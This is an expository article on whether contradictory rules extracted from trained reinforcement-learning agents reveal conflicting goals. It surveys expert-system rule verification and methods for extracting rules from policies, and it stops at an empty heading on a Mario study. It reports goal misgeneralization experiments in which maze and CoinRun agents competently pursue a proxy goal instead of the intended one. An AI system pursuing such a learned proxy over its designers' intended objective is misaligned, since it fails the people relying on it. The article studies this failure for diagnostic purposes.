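# Contradictory decision rules as evidence of conflicting goals in learned agents

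## Rules, goals and what a contradiction might reveal

Training a neural network to act, for example to play a game or steer a robot, produces a large set of numbers, often millions, and nobody can read the network's behaviour directly from them. One old remedy is to describe the network with rules of the form "in this situation, it takes this action", which people can read and check against each other. Sometimes two rules contradict each other by giving different actions for the same situation. The contradiction may only be a flaw in the description, or it may be a sign that the network learned two goals that lead to the same action in most situations but to different actions in others.

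### A mouse in a maze

A simulated mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese can move up, down, left or right at each time step. The mouse is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its *policy* is the function that maps its observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The probability of action a in situation s is written π(a | s).

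Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state, acts, and then observes the next state and a single number, the *reward*. The designer of the mouse might give a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and −0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that the agent collects more total reward.

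According to the same textbook, the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". Under this common usage, an agent with one reward has only one goal by definition. Here, *goal* means an outcome that the agent's choices reliably bring about across varied situations, so goals have to be discovered by observation. Reaching the cheese is a goal if the mouse does so wherever the cheese is placed, but if the mouse always ends up in the top-right corner instead, then the corner is the goal, regardless of what the designer rewarded. *Competing goals* are two or more goals in one agent that call for different actions in some situations.

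A *rule* states that the agent takes (or avoids) a certain action if certain conditions hold. A *rule base* is a set of rules meant to be used together, and *extraction* is any procedure that produces rules describing a trained network. For example, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) ran a trained agent in the video game PAC-Man, recorded what it did in each situation and gave the records to a rule-learning program. One resulting rule is that the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north. Another is that it goes north when there is a pellet to the north, a particular ghost to the west, and no wall to the north or west.

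Extracted rules usually have exceptions, so it helps to measure each rule's accuracy and coverage. *Rule accuracy* is the share of situations meeting a rule's conditions in which the policy does what the rule states. *Coverage* is the share of all situations that meet those conditions. *Fidelity* measures how often the rule base as a whole gives the same action as the network.

Suppose a researcher records the mouse in 1,000 situations and extracts two rules:

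- If the cheese is within ten steps, the mouse moves towards the cheese.
- If the way to the top-right corner is open, the mouse moves towards the corner.

The cheese rule applies in 400 situations and is right in 360 of them. The corner rule applies in 500 and is right in 450. Both rules have an accuracy of 90%, and their coverage is 40% and 50% respectively. Suppose the conditions of both rules hold in 150 situations, which make up the *overlap* of the two rules. In 90 of these, the same step leads towards both the cheese and the corner, so the rules agree. In the other 60, the cheese and the corner lie in different directions, so the rules are in *contradiction*, meaning that both apply but give incompatible conclusions.

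The mouse makes only one move at a time, so at least one rule is wrong in each of those 60 situations. This is consistent with the accuracy figures because the rules have 90 exceptions between them, and it shows that two rules can contradict each other even when both are good summaries of an agent.

### From a contradiction to two goals

The idea under test is that such a contradiction is a symptom. If the extracted rules send the mouse both to the cheese and to the corner from the same square of the same maze, the mouse may have learned both goals. For that conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

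1. The rules conflict.
2. The conflict is in the policy, and not only in the description of it.
3. Separate mechanisms in the network produce the conflict.
4. Those mechanisms serve different goals.

Each of these needs its own test, and each can turn out false while everything above it in the list is true.

Two rules that give opposite moves conflict only if some situation could satisfy the conditions of both. A rule for mazes with the cheese in the bottom row and a rule for mazes with the cheese beside the top-right corner do not conflict, because no maze fits both. A checking program needs some knowledge of the domain to recognise this. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) supplies that knowledge as background constraints, for example that a person has a salary if and only if they are 18 or over. Under that constraint, a rule about salaried people and a rule about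 children cannot apply to the same person, although the wording of the rules alone would allow it.

Even when two rules genuinely conflict, the contradiction may be an *artifact*, produced by the extraction procedure and absent from the policy. This can easily happen with a mouse that always heads for the cheese when it is within five steps and for the corner otherwise. An extractor that gets the distance wrong or omits it will produce contradictory rules, even though the policy is consistent. Researchers can check for this by running the network in states where both rules apply. If it always makes the same choice there, or if some condition missing from the rules predicts its choice, the extracted rules were wrong or incomplete. If it splits its probability between the two moves, or its choice varies and no such condition can be found, the conflict is in the policy itself.

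Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, uses a stricter definition, in which a rule must hold for every possible input. No network could obey a contradictory set of such rules, so any contradiction proves that the extraction algorithm made a mistake. This inference does not work for rules that hold only nine times out of ten.

The orderly mouse also shows that a rule base without contradictions is weak evidence of a single goal. The mouse pursues the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, yet a good extractor would describe it with consistent rules. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a real network that behaves in roughly this way.

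Even if the conflict is real and the policy does go both ways, a single mechanism could be behind it. A mouse that only follows the right-hand wall will reach the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. An extractor might well summarise its walks by both rules, though no part of the network tracks either place. To tell this mouse from one whose network has a cheese-tracking part and a corner-tracking part, a researcher needs an *intervention*, which is a change to the network's internal activity made to see how the mouse's behaviour changes. If the two parts are separate, suppressing the suspected cheese-tracking part should leave the walks to the corner intact.

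Finally, two mechanisms can share a goal. One might steer the mouse towards cheese it can see, while another takes it to the corner when it sees none, because that is where cheese usually turned up. They produce different moves, but both help the mouse get cheese.

An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this last judgement can be. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a grid to a goal square. On some grids it had to fetch a key and open a door to get there, and it always did. The researchers removed the door from other grids, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It is unclear whether this makes the key a second goal. The key does attract the agent, but 17% is far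 from "reliably", and the agent reached the goal square in 98.9% of those runs. Arghal and colleagues write that there is "no established methodology for reliably attributing goals" to such systems, and finding a contradiction between rules does not provide one.

### Why anyone wants the diagnosis

An agent with two goals may look flawless in training if both goals lead to the same actions there, but behave differently afterwards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a closely related failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. They distinguish the *intended objective*, which the reward expresses, from the *behavioural objective*, which the agent appears to optimise.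 In their view, a mismatch can be more dangerous than plain incompetence because the agent skilfully pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition of this failure from reinforcement learning to any learning system.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for this kind of failure. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak because almost any real task meets them, but meeting them does not guarantee that the agent learns the proxy.

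Reward cannot distinguish between goals that call for the same actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this formally. Suppose two objectives, U and V, have exactly the same optimal policies in a set of training environments, and training may return any capable agent that is optimal for U in those environments. Training may then return an agent that optimises V, because that agent's behaviour in training is also optimal for U. If the best policies for V are very poor by the standard of U in some environment outside the training set, the agent will do badly there.

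The proof concerns an agent with one wrong goal, but the same reasoning applies to an agent with two goals. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse earns the same reward whether it pursues the cheese, pursues the corner or switches between the two, so the reward does not select against the extra goal.

There is some evidence that surplus goals persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage with another goal object, which sometimes shared a colour or shape with the first. The researchers then offered the agents pairs of objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features of the first object, even when the second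 object lacked them, and agents that had trained on more features pursued more kinds of object. Part of the reason for the study is that today's leading AI systems also go through several stages of training with different objectives.

For each of these same agents, however, Brown and Young gave every object a score and used the scores to predict choices in pairs that had not been used to fit them. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of cases. An agent can therefore be drawn to several things and still have a fairly consistent order of preference among them, which is quite different from having two competing goals.

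Extracted rules might reveal a problem before the agent encounters the situation that exposes it. In the mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, "moves towards the cheese" and "moves towards the corner" are equally accurate and never conflict in any recorded situation. But if neither rule has a condition about where the cheese lies, a logical check can apply both to an untried maze with the cheese elsewhere and find that they contradict each other. The agent in that experiment went to the corner, so the contradiction would have wrongly suggested competing goals, but it would still have been a very good hint about which maze to test next.

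The right response to a contradiction also depends on its cause. In CoinRun, a platform game, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent had learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been, and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent skipped it much less often. More varied training of this kind can help an agent that has learned the wrong goal or an extra one, but it won't help if the only fault is that the rule extractor drops conditions.

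### Two literatures that seldom meet

Checking rules for contradictions is an old practice that developed around expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. Their builders searched rule bases for *anomalies*, patterns that suggest an error. Paschke, in *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies*, describes anomalies as symptoms of genuine errors. An expert system consists of its rules, but a trained agent also has a network behind them, so a contradiction may come from either the rules or the network.

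Researchers have mostly used rules extracted from networks for purposes other than finding contradictions. In NASA-sponsored work, Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, extracted if-then rules from a network for aircraft flight control to help verify it. They compared the rules with the written requirements, for instance to see whether inputs stayed within their permitted ranges, but not with each other. More recently, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, proposed several measures for logical rules extracted from reinforcement-learning agents, including how well the rules match the agent's behaviour and how far two sets of rules differ, but none for contradiction within a set. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules formally.

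The nearest precedent is an appendix to Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They fitted a decision tree to each of a small group of neurons in a robot's controller, so that each neuron's activity implied a description of the robot's state. They then checked whether the descriptions could all be true at once. Two descriptions would conflict if, for example, a quantity were at most 3 in one and at least 4 in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a conflict could arise because the policy failed to learn compatible strategies across its neurons or because the interpreting procedure introduced an error, but they do not distinguish between the two.

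No published study appears to have traced a contradiction in an agent's extracted rules to a pair of conflicting goals. Drawing that inference requires combining logical checks from research on expert systems with reinforcement learning experiments on what agents pursue.

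## How expert-system rule bases are checked

Besides its rule base, an expert system has an *inference engine*, a program that applies the rules to a case. The user enters facts about the case. When the facts satisfy a rule's conditions, the rule *fires*, meaning the engine adds the rule's conclusion to the facts. The new fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule, so a conclusion can rest on a chain of rules.

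Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, defined four kinds of anomaly in such rule bases and compared five programs that search for them. Six rules from one of their examples are enough to show all four kinds:

1. If a person is a university member and is enrolled, the person is a student.
2. If a person is a student and has no bachelor's degree, the person is an undergraduate.
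3. If a person is a student, the person is an undergraduate.
4. If a person is a student and has a bachelor's degree, the person is a graduate student.
5. If a person is a university member and is not enrolled, the person is staff.
6. If a person is a student, the person is enrolled.

A rule has the form L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ → M, where each L is a condition, ∧ means "and", and M is the conclusion. The symbol ¬ means "not", so rule 2 is student ∧ ¬degree → undergraduate.

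The user states whether the person is a university member, whether they are enrolled, and whether they have a bachelor's degree. The possible final conclusions are undergraduate, graduate student and staff, while "student" is only an intermediate conclusion.

A checker also needs background constraints, which Preece and colleagues state as *impermissible sets*, combinations of facts that cannot occur. Suppose the builders declare two of them: nobody is both an undergraduate and a graduate student, and nobody is enrolled without being a university member. Three yes-or-no inputs allow eight cases, and the second declaration excludes two. In the other six, the rules give these results:

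| University member | Enrolled | Bachelor's degree | Final conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | undergraduate (rule 3), graduate student (rule 4) |
| yes | yes | no | undergraduate (rules 2 and 3) |
| yes | no | yes | staff (rule 5) |
| yes | no | no | staff (rule 5) |
| no | no | yes | none |
| no | no | no | none |

### The four anomalies

A rule is *redundant* if, in every permissible case, the final conclusions would be the same without it. Rule 3 *subsumes* rule 2, meaning that they have the same conclusion and every condition of rule 3 is also a condition of rule 2. Rule 2 is therefore redundant, because rule 3 applies whenever it does. Duplicate rules are the extreme case, in which the conditions are the same too. A rule is also redundant if it is *unfireable*, meaning that its conditions can never all hold. "If a person is an undergraduate and a graduate student, the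 person is a student" would be unfireable here, since the builders have declared that combination impossible.

A rule base K contains a *contradiction*, which Preece and colleagues call ambivalence, if K and some permissible set of input facts E together imply every element of an impermissible set {N₁, …, Nₖ}. The first row of the table is an example, because rules 3 and 4 make an enrolled member with a degree both an undergraduate and a graduate student. Rules 2 and 4 never contradict each other, because one applies only to members with a degree and the other only to members without one.

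*Circularity* means that a chain of rules leads back to its starting point. By rule 1, anyone who is enrolled is a student, and by rule 6, anyone who is a student is enrolled. Some engines work backwards from a question. To find out whether a person is a student, such an engine would look for evidence of enrolment, find rule 6 and start looking for evidence that the person is a student. The loop does no harm if the user can enter whether the person is enrolled.

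Finally, a *gap*, or deficiency, is a permissible case that leads to no final conclusion. The last two rows of the table are gaps because the rules lead to no conclusion about people outside the university.

Preece and colleagues stress that an anomaly is not always an error. Even when there is an error, the anomaly may point to the wrong rule. Deleting rule 2 is the obvious way to remove the redundancy above, but it changes no conclusion and leaves the contradiction in place. More likely, rule 3 is faulty because somebody forgot the condition "and has no bachelor's degree". Deleting rule 3 removes both the redundancy and the contradiction. Both deletions are logically possible, so only someone who knows how universities work can tell which rule is false.

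### Declaring what cannot be true together

Without the first declaration, a checker would find no contradiction in the six rules. Logically, "undergraduate" and "graduate student" are different labels, and a person might have both. A program can find a contradiction unaided only when one statement is the negation of another.

EVA, a checker that the Lockheed Corporation developed from 1986 to 1993, had a basic and an extended check for contradictions. According to Preece (1994), in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the basic check could detect that a rule base implied both "male" and "not male" of the same person. Detecting a conflict between "male" and "pregnant" required the extended check and a declaration that the two are incompatible.

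Experts in the subject have to declare which combinations are not allowed, and they rarely think of all of them at first. Preece and colleagues expected the list to grow as each round of checking turned up combinations that nobody had thought to exclude. The number of contradictions reported therefore depends partly on how much work went into the constraints. Some constraints take almost no work. If a quantity can have only one value at a time, such as the dose of a drug or the next move of an agent, any two different values are incompatible.

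Constraints on inputs can remove both contradictions and gaps because they exclude cases where these might occur, whereas constraints on conclusions can only add contradictions. Without the declaration about enrolment, for example, the table would have two more rows, both with no conclusion.

### From single rules to whole chains

The checks that need the least computation take one rule at a time and look up its conditions and conclusion in tables of the system's inputs and outputs. They find conditions that no input or other rule can satisfy, inputs that no rule uses, and conclusions that are neither outputs nor used by another rule. In an example from Preece and colleagues, a rule that concludes "PROFESOR" is useless because no other rule mentions the misspelt word and it is not a declared output. The computation needed grows in proportion to the number of rules.

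The next level of checking compares every pair of rules. For n rules this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 15 for the six rules above and 79,800 for a rule base of 400. The first well-known checker, described in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982), worked at this level. They built it for ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford on treating cancer patients. The program grouped rules that set the same quantity in the same context, for example the dose of one drug within one course of chemotherapy. It then listed every combination of values that the conditions could take, with the rules that applied to each. Combinations whose rules gave different answers were conflicts, and combinations with no rule were gaps.

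CHECK, which Lockheed developed before EVA, was meant for rule bases in general. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, report using it on a wide variety of them. It compared the "if" parts of each pair of rules in one table and the "then" parts in another. For rules 3 and 4 above, the entries are "subset" and "conflict", which together indicate a contradiction. A third table recorded which conclusions serve as conditions in other rules, and it shows loops such as the one between rules 1 and 6.

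Pairwise checks of this kind look for two rules with incompatible conclusions where the conditions of one include all the conditions of the other. They miss contradictions between rules whose conditions only partly overlap. Suppose rule 5 classified every university member who teaches as staff, and the builders declared that nobody is both staff and a student. A teacher who enrols on a course would then satisfy both rule 1 and the new rule 5, although neither rule's conditions include all of the other's. The cheese and corner rules for the mouse overlap in the same way, so a simple pairwise check would miss their contradiction too.

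Other contradictions appear only after several steps. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, give an example with five rules, of which four matter here:

- P ∧ Q → A
- R ∧ Q → B
- A → D
- B → ¬D

The last two rules have no condition in common. If the user enters only P and Q, the system concludes A and D without contradiction. If the user also enters R, the system concludes B and then ¬D, which contradicts D. Zhang and Luqi argue that a rule base can seem consistent until a particular fact is entered, so a check has to cover all legitimate inputs and not only the facts already present.

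KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, did this by giving each conclusion a *label*, a list of the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. It started with the rules that depend only on inputs and worked upwards. In Zhang and Luqi's example, the label of D is {P, Q} and that of ¬D is {Q, R}. Neither set contains the other, so KB-Reducer would combine them into {P, Q, R} and look for a declaration that forbids the combination. If it found none, it would report a potential contradiction. EVA instead worked backwards from each set of conclusions that the builders had declared incompatible, searching for inputs that would prove all of them.

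Tracing chains of rules takes a lot of computing time. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, estimate the number of paths at about bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of two rules give 9 paths and chains of ten rules give 59,049. KB-Reducer needed ten hours to check a rule base of 570 rules. Still, Preece and Shinghal found that chains in real systems were short, and none of the systems they checked came close to the worst case. Running time depended on the breadth and depth of the reasoning far more than on the number of rules.

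The search for gaps can grow even faster. If the conditions involve p quantities with m possible values each, there are mᵖ combinations to examine. For one rule base with 49 quantities and three values each, the ONCOCIN method would have had to generate about 2.4 × 10²³ combinations. COVER, a later program from Concordia University in Montreal, generated only about 11,000. It started with the smallest combinations, and when no rule covered one, it skipped every larger combination containing it. It also considered only quantities that existing rules connected, so it could miss a gap involving two quantities that no rule linked.

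Some researchers doubted that such a search was worth doing. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* points out that most possible combinations may never occur in practice, and that experts start to speculate when asked about cases outside their experience.

COVER ran the three levels of checking separately. This saves work because a contradictory pair of rules at the end of many chains produces a separate report for each chain unless someone fixes the pair first. KB-Reducer could not compute labels for a rule base with a loop, so someone would have to remove rule 6 from the university example before KB-Reducer could find the contradiction between rules 3 and 4.

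### COVER on working systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems that other people had built. Three were in regular use and two were demonstrations, but the developers had tested all five by other means and delivered them to their users. Preece (1998), in *Building the Right System Right*, lists the anomalies in four of them:

| System | Purpose | Rules or equivalent units | Redundancies | Contradictions | Loops | Gaps |
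|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | fault diagnosis for NASA | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN | health care planning in the UK | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | fault diagnosis for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

That makes 118 anomalies in systems that were supposed to be finished. The table does not separate real errors from false alarms, but Preece writes that COVER found real and potentially serious faults in every system. The counts may already leave out some false alarms. For example, they include no gaps for DMS1, although Preece and Shinghal describe one that COVER reported there, which turned out to be harmless.

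One real error in the NASA system was in a rule for diagnosing a failure to correct a roll. The rule required a control function called AAH to be off and a gyroscope to be on. These conditions were incompatible, so the rule could never fire. It should have required AAH to be on. COVER could find this mistake only because it had a declaration that the two conditions cannot hold together.

DISPLAN, which helped to plan patients' care, contained a contradiction that was harder to spot. If a patient was homeless, one rule set "going home" to "no", and another set every category on a list for assessing the patient's home to "irrelevant". The rules conflicted because the list included "going home" by default, and DISPLAN allowed only one value for "going home".

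The contradiction is hard to see because "going home" doesn't appear in the second rule. That rule uses a variable that stands for any category on the list, and the contradiction appears only when "going home" replaces the variable. Preece and Shinghal suspected that variables make designers more likely to make such mistakes, and DISPLAN was the only one of the five systems to use them extensively. The builders could remove the contradiction by taking "going home" off the list or by adding an exception to the second rule.

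Preece and Shinghal found that anomalies frequently corresponded to errors, with three main exceptions. Designers had included some loops deliberately to model cyclical reasoning. Some gaps were cases in which the system was meant to do nothing, as the university rules might for people outside the university. And in some pairs where one rule subsumed the other, the order of the rules ensured that the right one fired. Checks on single rules worked best because they were fast and what they found was very likely to be an error.

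These checks help, but they leave many errors undiscovered. Preece (2001), in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, reviews several experiments in which researchers planted faults in expert systems. In two systems from the nuclear power industry, people with a checking tool found almost twice as many faults as people without one, and took 18% less time. In an aerospace system with 207 rules, a checker for redundancy and contradiction found at least 35% of the planted faults in each of three faulty versions. Adding a gap checker and a program that generates test cases raised the figure to at least 61%. A basic pairwise checker did worse on a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing, finding 19% to 38% of the faults, depending on the stage of development at which they had entered. Test cases chosen from the system's requirements revealed 62% to 92%. Preece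 discounts this last comparison somewhat because the checker was very simple and the system small enough to test exhaustively.

### Conflicts that rule order settles

All these checks treat a rule base as a set of statements that are true or false together, but many inference engines do not use it that way. When several rules apply at once, these engines use a *conflict resolution* strategy to choose which one fires, such as taking the first in the list.

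Two rules in DMS1, the telephone company's system, depended on the order in which they were listed. The first applied when four particular fault lamps were on and recommended replacing two sets of cards at a certain terminal. The second applied when three of those lamps were on, whatever the state of the fourth, and recommended replacing only one set there. When all four lamps were on, both rules applied and gave different advice. The engine always used the first matching rule, and the designer had put the more specific rule first, so users got the intended advice.

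COVER reported the pair as redundant because both rules formally reached the same conclusion, "done it", and set the advice text only as a side effect. A checker that treated the advice as the conclusion would have reported a contradiction. The result therefore depends on what counts as a conclusion as well as on the order of the rules.

Preece and Shinghal considered adding "and the fourth lamp is off" to the second rule, which would have made the pair correct in any order. They decided against it because it would have made the rules more complicated, but they still thought the warning was useful. Part of the system's knowledge was in the order of the rules rather than their wording, so someone could break the system by rearranging the rules or moving them to another inference engine.

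The ONCOCIN checker accounted for rule order from the start. Suwa and colleagues divided the rules into "initial" rules, which the engine tried first, "normal" rules, and "default" rules, which it tried only if everything else failed. In their example, the rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan. For a patient with good blood counts in the first cycle of chemotherapy, immediately after significant radiation, rule 80 gave 250 mg per square metre of body surface. Rule 76 gave the previous dose plus 50 mg per square metre. The checker did not report a conflict because rule 76 was a default rule and could never override rule 80.

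One reported conflict was between rules 600 and 69, which both applied to patients with poor blood counts in a later treatment cycle, just after radiation. Rule 600 gave the previous dose or 250 mg per square metre, whichever was lower, while rule 69 reduced that amount further because of the blood counts. Both were normal rules, so nothing in the design determined which should take precedence.

ONCOCIN would still have recommended a single dose, because it stopped looking once one rule had supplied it. The doctor would have seen no sign of the conflicting rule. A single answer from the engine therefore does not show that a conflict is harmless, just as a neural network's choice of one action does not rule out internal support for another. The designers had decided which of rules 80 and 76 should take precedence, but with rules 600 and 69 the dose would have depended on which rule the engine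 tried first.

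## Extracting rules from a trained policy

Before running any of these checks on a neural network, researchers have to extract rules from it. They usually record what the agent does in many situations, describe those situations with a small set of features, and fit rules to the records. Each step affects which contradictions can appear, but the format of the rules matters most because some formats cannot contain a contradiction, even when the agent's goals conflict.

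### Recording the agent's choices

The simplest record pairs each situation the agent meets with the action it takes. Ordinary runs cover only some of the possible situations and may miss those where two goals diverge. For a small task, a researcher can list every reachable situation. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists all 16,944 for a puzzle with a key and a locked door. For larger tasks, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) groups the visited situations into clusters, adds a little random noise to the cluster centres, and runs the network on the resulting points. This also stops the most frequently visited situations from dominating the data.

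Another problem arises if the rules control the agent in place of the network. Small errors take the agent into situations that the network never visited, where the rules make further errors. A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the agent with the rules, records what the network would have done in the situations it reaches, and refits the rules with these records added to the data. In Garrido-Merchán's tests on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the network scored 221. Rules fitted in a single pass crashed the spacecraft and scored between −467 and −240, even though more detailed rules agreed with the network more often. With DAgger, the rules reached 155.

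Recording only the most probable action can also hide a conflict. Suppose that at junctions where the cheese is to the left and the corner is straight up, the mouse's network gives "left" a probability of 0.52 and "up" a probability of 0.48. In 100 visits to such junctions, the mouse will go left about 52 times and up about 48 times, but a researcher who records only the most probable action will write down "left" every time. The rules will then be fitted to data that doesn't show the conflict.

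Always taking the most probable action can also produce a very different policy. Garrido-Merchán trained 15 agents on the key-and-door puzzle, where the best possible score is about 0.81, and stopped their training early. On average, these agents scored about 0.47 lower when they always took their most probable action than when they sampled actions according to their probabilities.

### Choosing features and ranges

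Rules can only include features that the researcher supplies. If none of those features represents the top-right corner, the mouse's trips there will look like exceptions to the cheese rule.

The features used in a rule also determine whether it carries over to new situations. Garrido-Merchán trained agents on another key-and-door task, on an 8 × 8 grid, and extracted rules in several forms. Decision trees that used the coordinates of objects, with tests such as "the agent's column is at least 5", scored 0.5 to 0.6 on that grid and zero on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. Rules with features such as "the agent is facing the key" scored about 0.95 or more on all three sizes.

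Numerical features such as speed usually have to be divided into ranges. One method is to give each range an equal share of the records. With B ranges for each of d features, there are Bᵈ combinations, so 12 ranges for each of LunarLander's eight features give about 430 million. Narrower ranges make the rules more faithful to the policy, but Garrido-Merchán proved that when the boundary between two actions is slanted, the share of errors falls only in proportion to 1/B. Badly placed ranges can also create false contradictions, which have to be tested for separately.

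Lopez-Miguel and colleagues avoid many of these small ranges by allowing slanted boundaries. For example, a condition might be that 0.7 times the position plus 0.3 times the speed is at most 0.5. Such a condition can replace many that each test a single variable, but it is harder to read.

### Fitting and measuring the rules

A rule-learning program searches for conditions that go with a particular action. CN2, a widely used program from 1989, adds conditions step by step and keeps the most promising candidates at each step. A common way to score a candidate is

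weighted relative accuracy = coverage × (rule accuracy − base rate),

where the base rate is the share of all situations in which the agent takes the rule's action. If the mouse moves left in 25% of situations, a rule for moving left with 20% coverage and 90% accuracy scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.25) = 0.13. The formula favours broad rules, and these are also the most likely to overlap.

After extracting the rules, the researcher measures each rule's accuracy and coverage and the whole set's fidelity, preferably on episodes not used for fitting. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also measure the rule base's size and its *performance*, meaning how well the rules do the task when they control the agent.

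Extracted rules can perform well without closely matching the network's decisions. Garrido-Merchán added a stage that edits the rules and keeps any edit that raises the score. On the early-stopped agents, the edited rules reached the best possible score in 14 of 15 cases but agreed with the network only about 71% of the time. That is a good result for someone who wants a controller, but the edits may have removed the faults that someone studying the network needs to see.

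### Formats that give one answer

The table shows what five formats could report about the mouse's divided junctions, assuming that the researcher recorded the moves it actually made.

| Format | Report for these junctions | Can a contradiction appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | "left", correct 52% of the time | no |
| Ordered rule list | the action of the first rule that applies | no, if read in order |
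| Rules mined separately for each action | "left" and "up" | yes |
| Ordered rules fitted to sets of near-equal actions | "left" or "up", whichever gives simpler rules | no |
| Summary of when the mouse goes left | "left", with 52% agreement and 48% disagreement | no, but the split is visible |

A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests, such as whether the cheese is to the left. Each branch ends in a *leaf*, which specifies an action, and the answers to the tests along the branch are the conditions of a rule for taking that action. Any two branches split at some test, where one requires "yes" and the other "no". No situation can meet the conditions of both rules, so they cannot contradict each other.

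VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), is the best-known method for extracting trees from reinforcement-learning agents. It repeats five steps:

1. Let the current policy play the task. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every situation it reaches with the network's action.
3. Add these records to those from earlier rounds.
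4. Draw a new sample from the records, favouring situations where a bad action would be costly.
5. Fit a tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight in step 4 as V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the network's expected reward from situation s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its expected reward if it first takes action a. A situation where every action is about equally good therefore gets almost no weight. The weighting makes sense for building a good controller, but it changes the mix of situations, so the accuracy and coverage of the rules should be measured on the original records.

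A grid of boxes has the same limitation as a tree. *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) divides the space of possible situations into non-overlapping boxes and gives each box one action. It chooses the action by running the network on five random points in the box and accepting an action if the network picks it for at least four of them. Otherwise it draws five new points.

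In a box where the network is evenly split between two actions, at least four of the five sampled points will agree by chance in 37.5% of draws. The procedure will therefore usually assign the box an arbitrary action within a few draws, and the final policy will not show the split. Recording the number of redraws would provide a useful warning.

An *ordered rule list* is read from the top, and the first rule that applies decides the action even if later rules also apply, as in the telephone company's expert system. One of the lists that Garrido-Merchán extracted contains a rule to operate the door when facing it and, further down, a rule to move towards the key if there is a path to it. An agent that faces the door without the key satisfies both conditions, but the list gives only the first action, operating the door.

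Ignoring the order of the rules would reveal such overlaps, but it would also create false contradictions. The program fits each rule only to the situations that earlier rules don't cover, so a late rule may be wrong about situations they do cover. Before comparing two rules from an ordered list, a researcher should remeasure each rule's accuracy on all the situations that meet its conditions.

### Rules that can overlap

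A program can also mine rules separately for each action. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a procedure that collects all the situations in which the agent took a given action, summarises them as a set of conditions, and weights each condition based on how often it went with that action. The procedure then repeats these steps for the next action. The same condition can appear under two actions, so the resulting rules can contradict each other.

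This procedure can also leave gaps, partly because it drops rare conditions. A further step then picks an action for situations that no rule covers. That step is useful if the rules will replace the agent, but anyone looking for anomalies should run the checks before it.

Mining rules separately may not reveal a conflict. If the program keeps only rules that are at least 80% accurate, it will reject both "left" and "up" as rules about the divided junctions alone. The conflict would still appear where two broader rules overlap, such as the cheese and corner rules, which are 90% accurate.

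Overlapping rules may also be poor controllers. Garrido-Merchán compared an ordered list with an unordered set whose rules vote when several apply. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the network scored about 490. Averaged over several levels of detail, a standard decision tree scored 78.5 points more than the ordered list, which scored 59 points more than the voting rules. The voting rules could show a conflict but were the worst substitute for the network, so a researcher may need one rule base for diagnosis and another for control.

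### The Mario study

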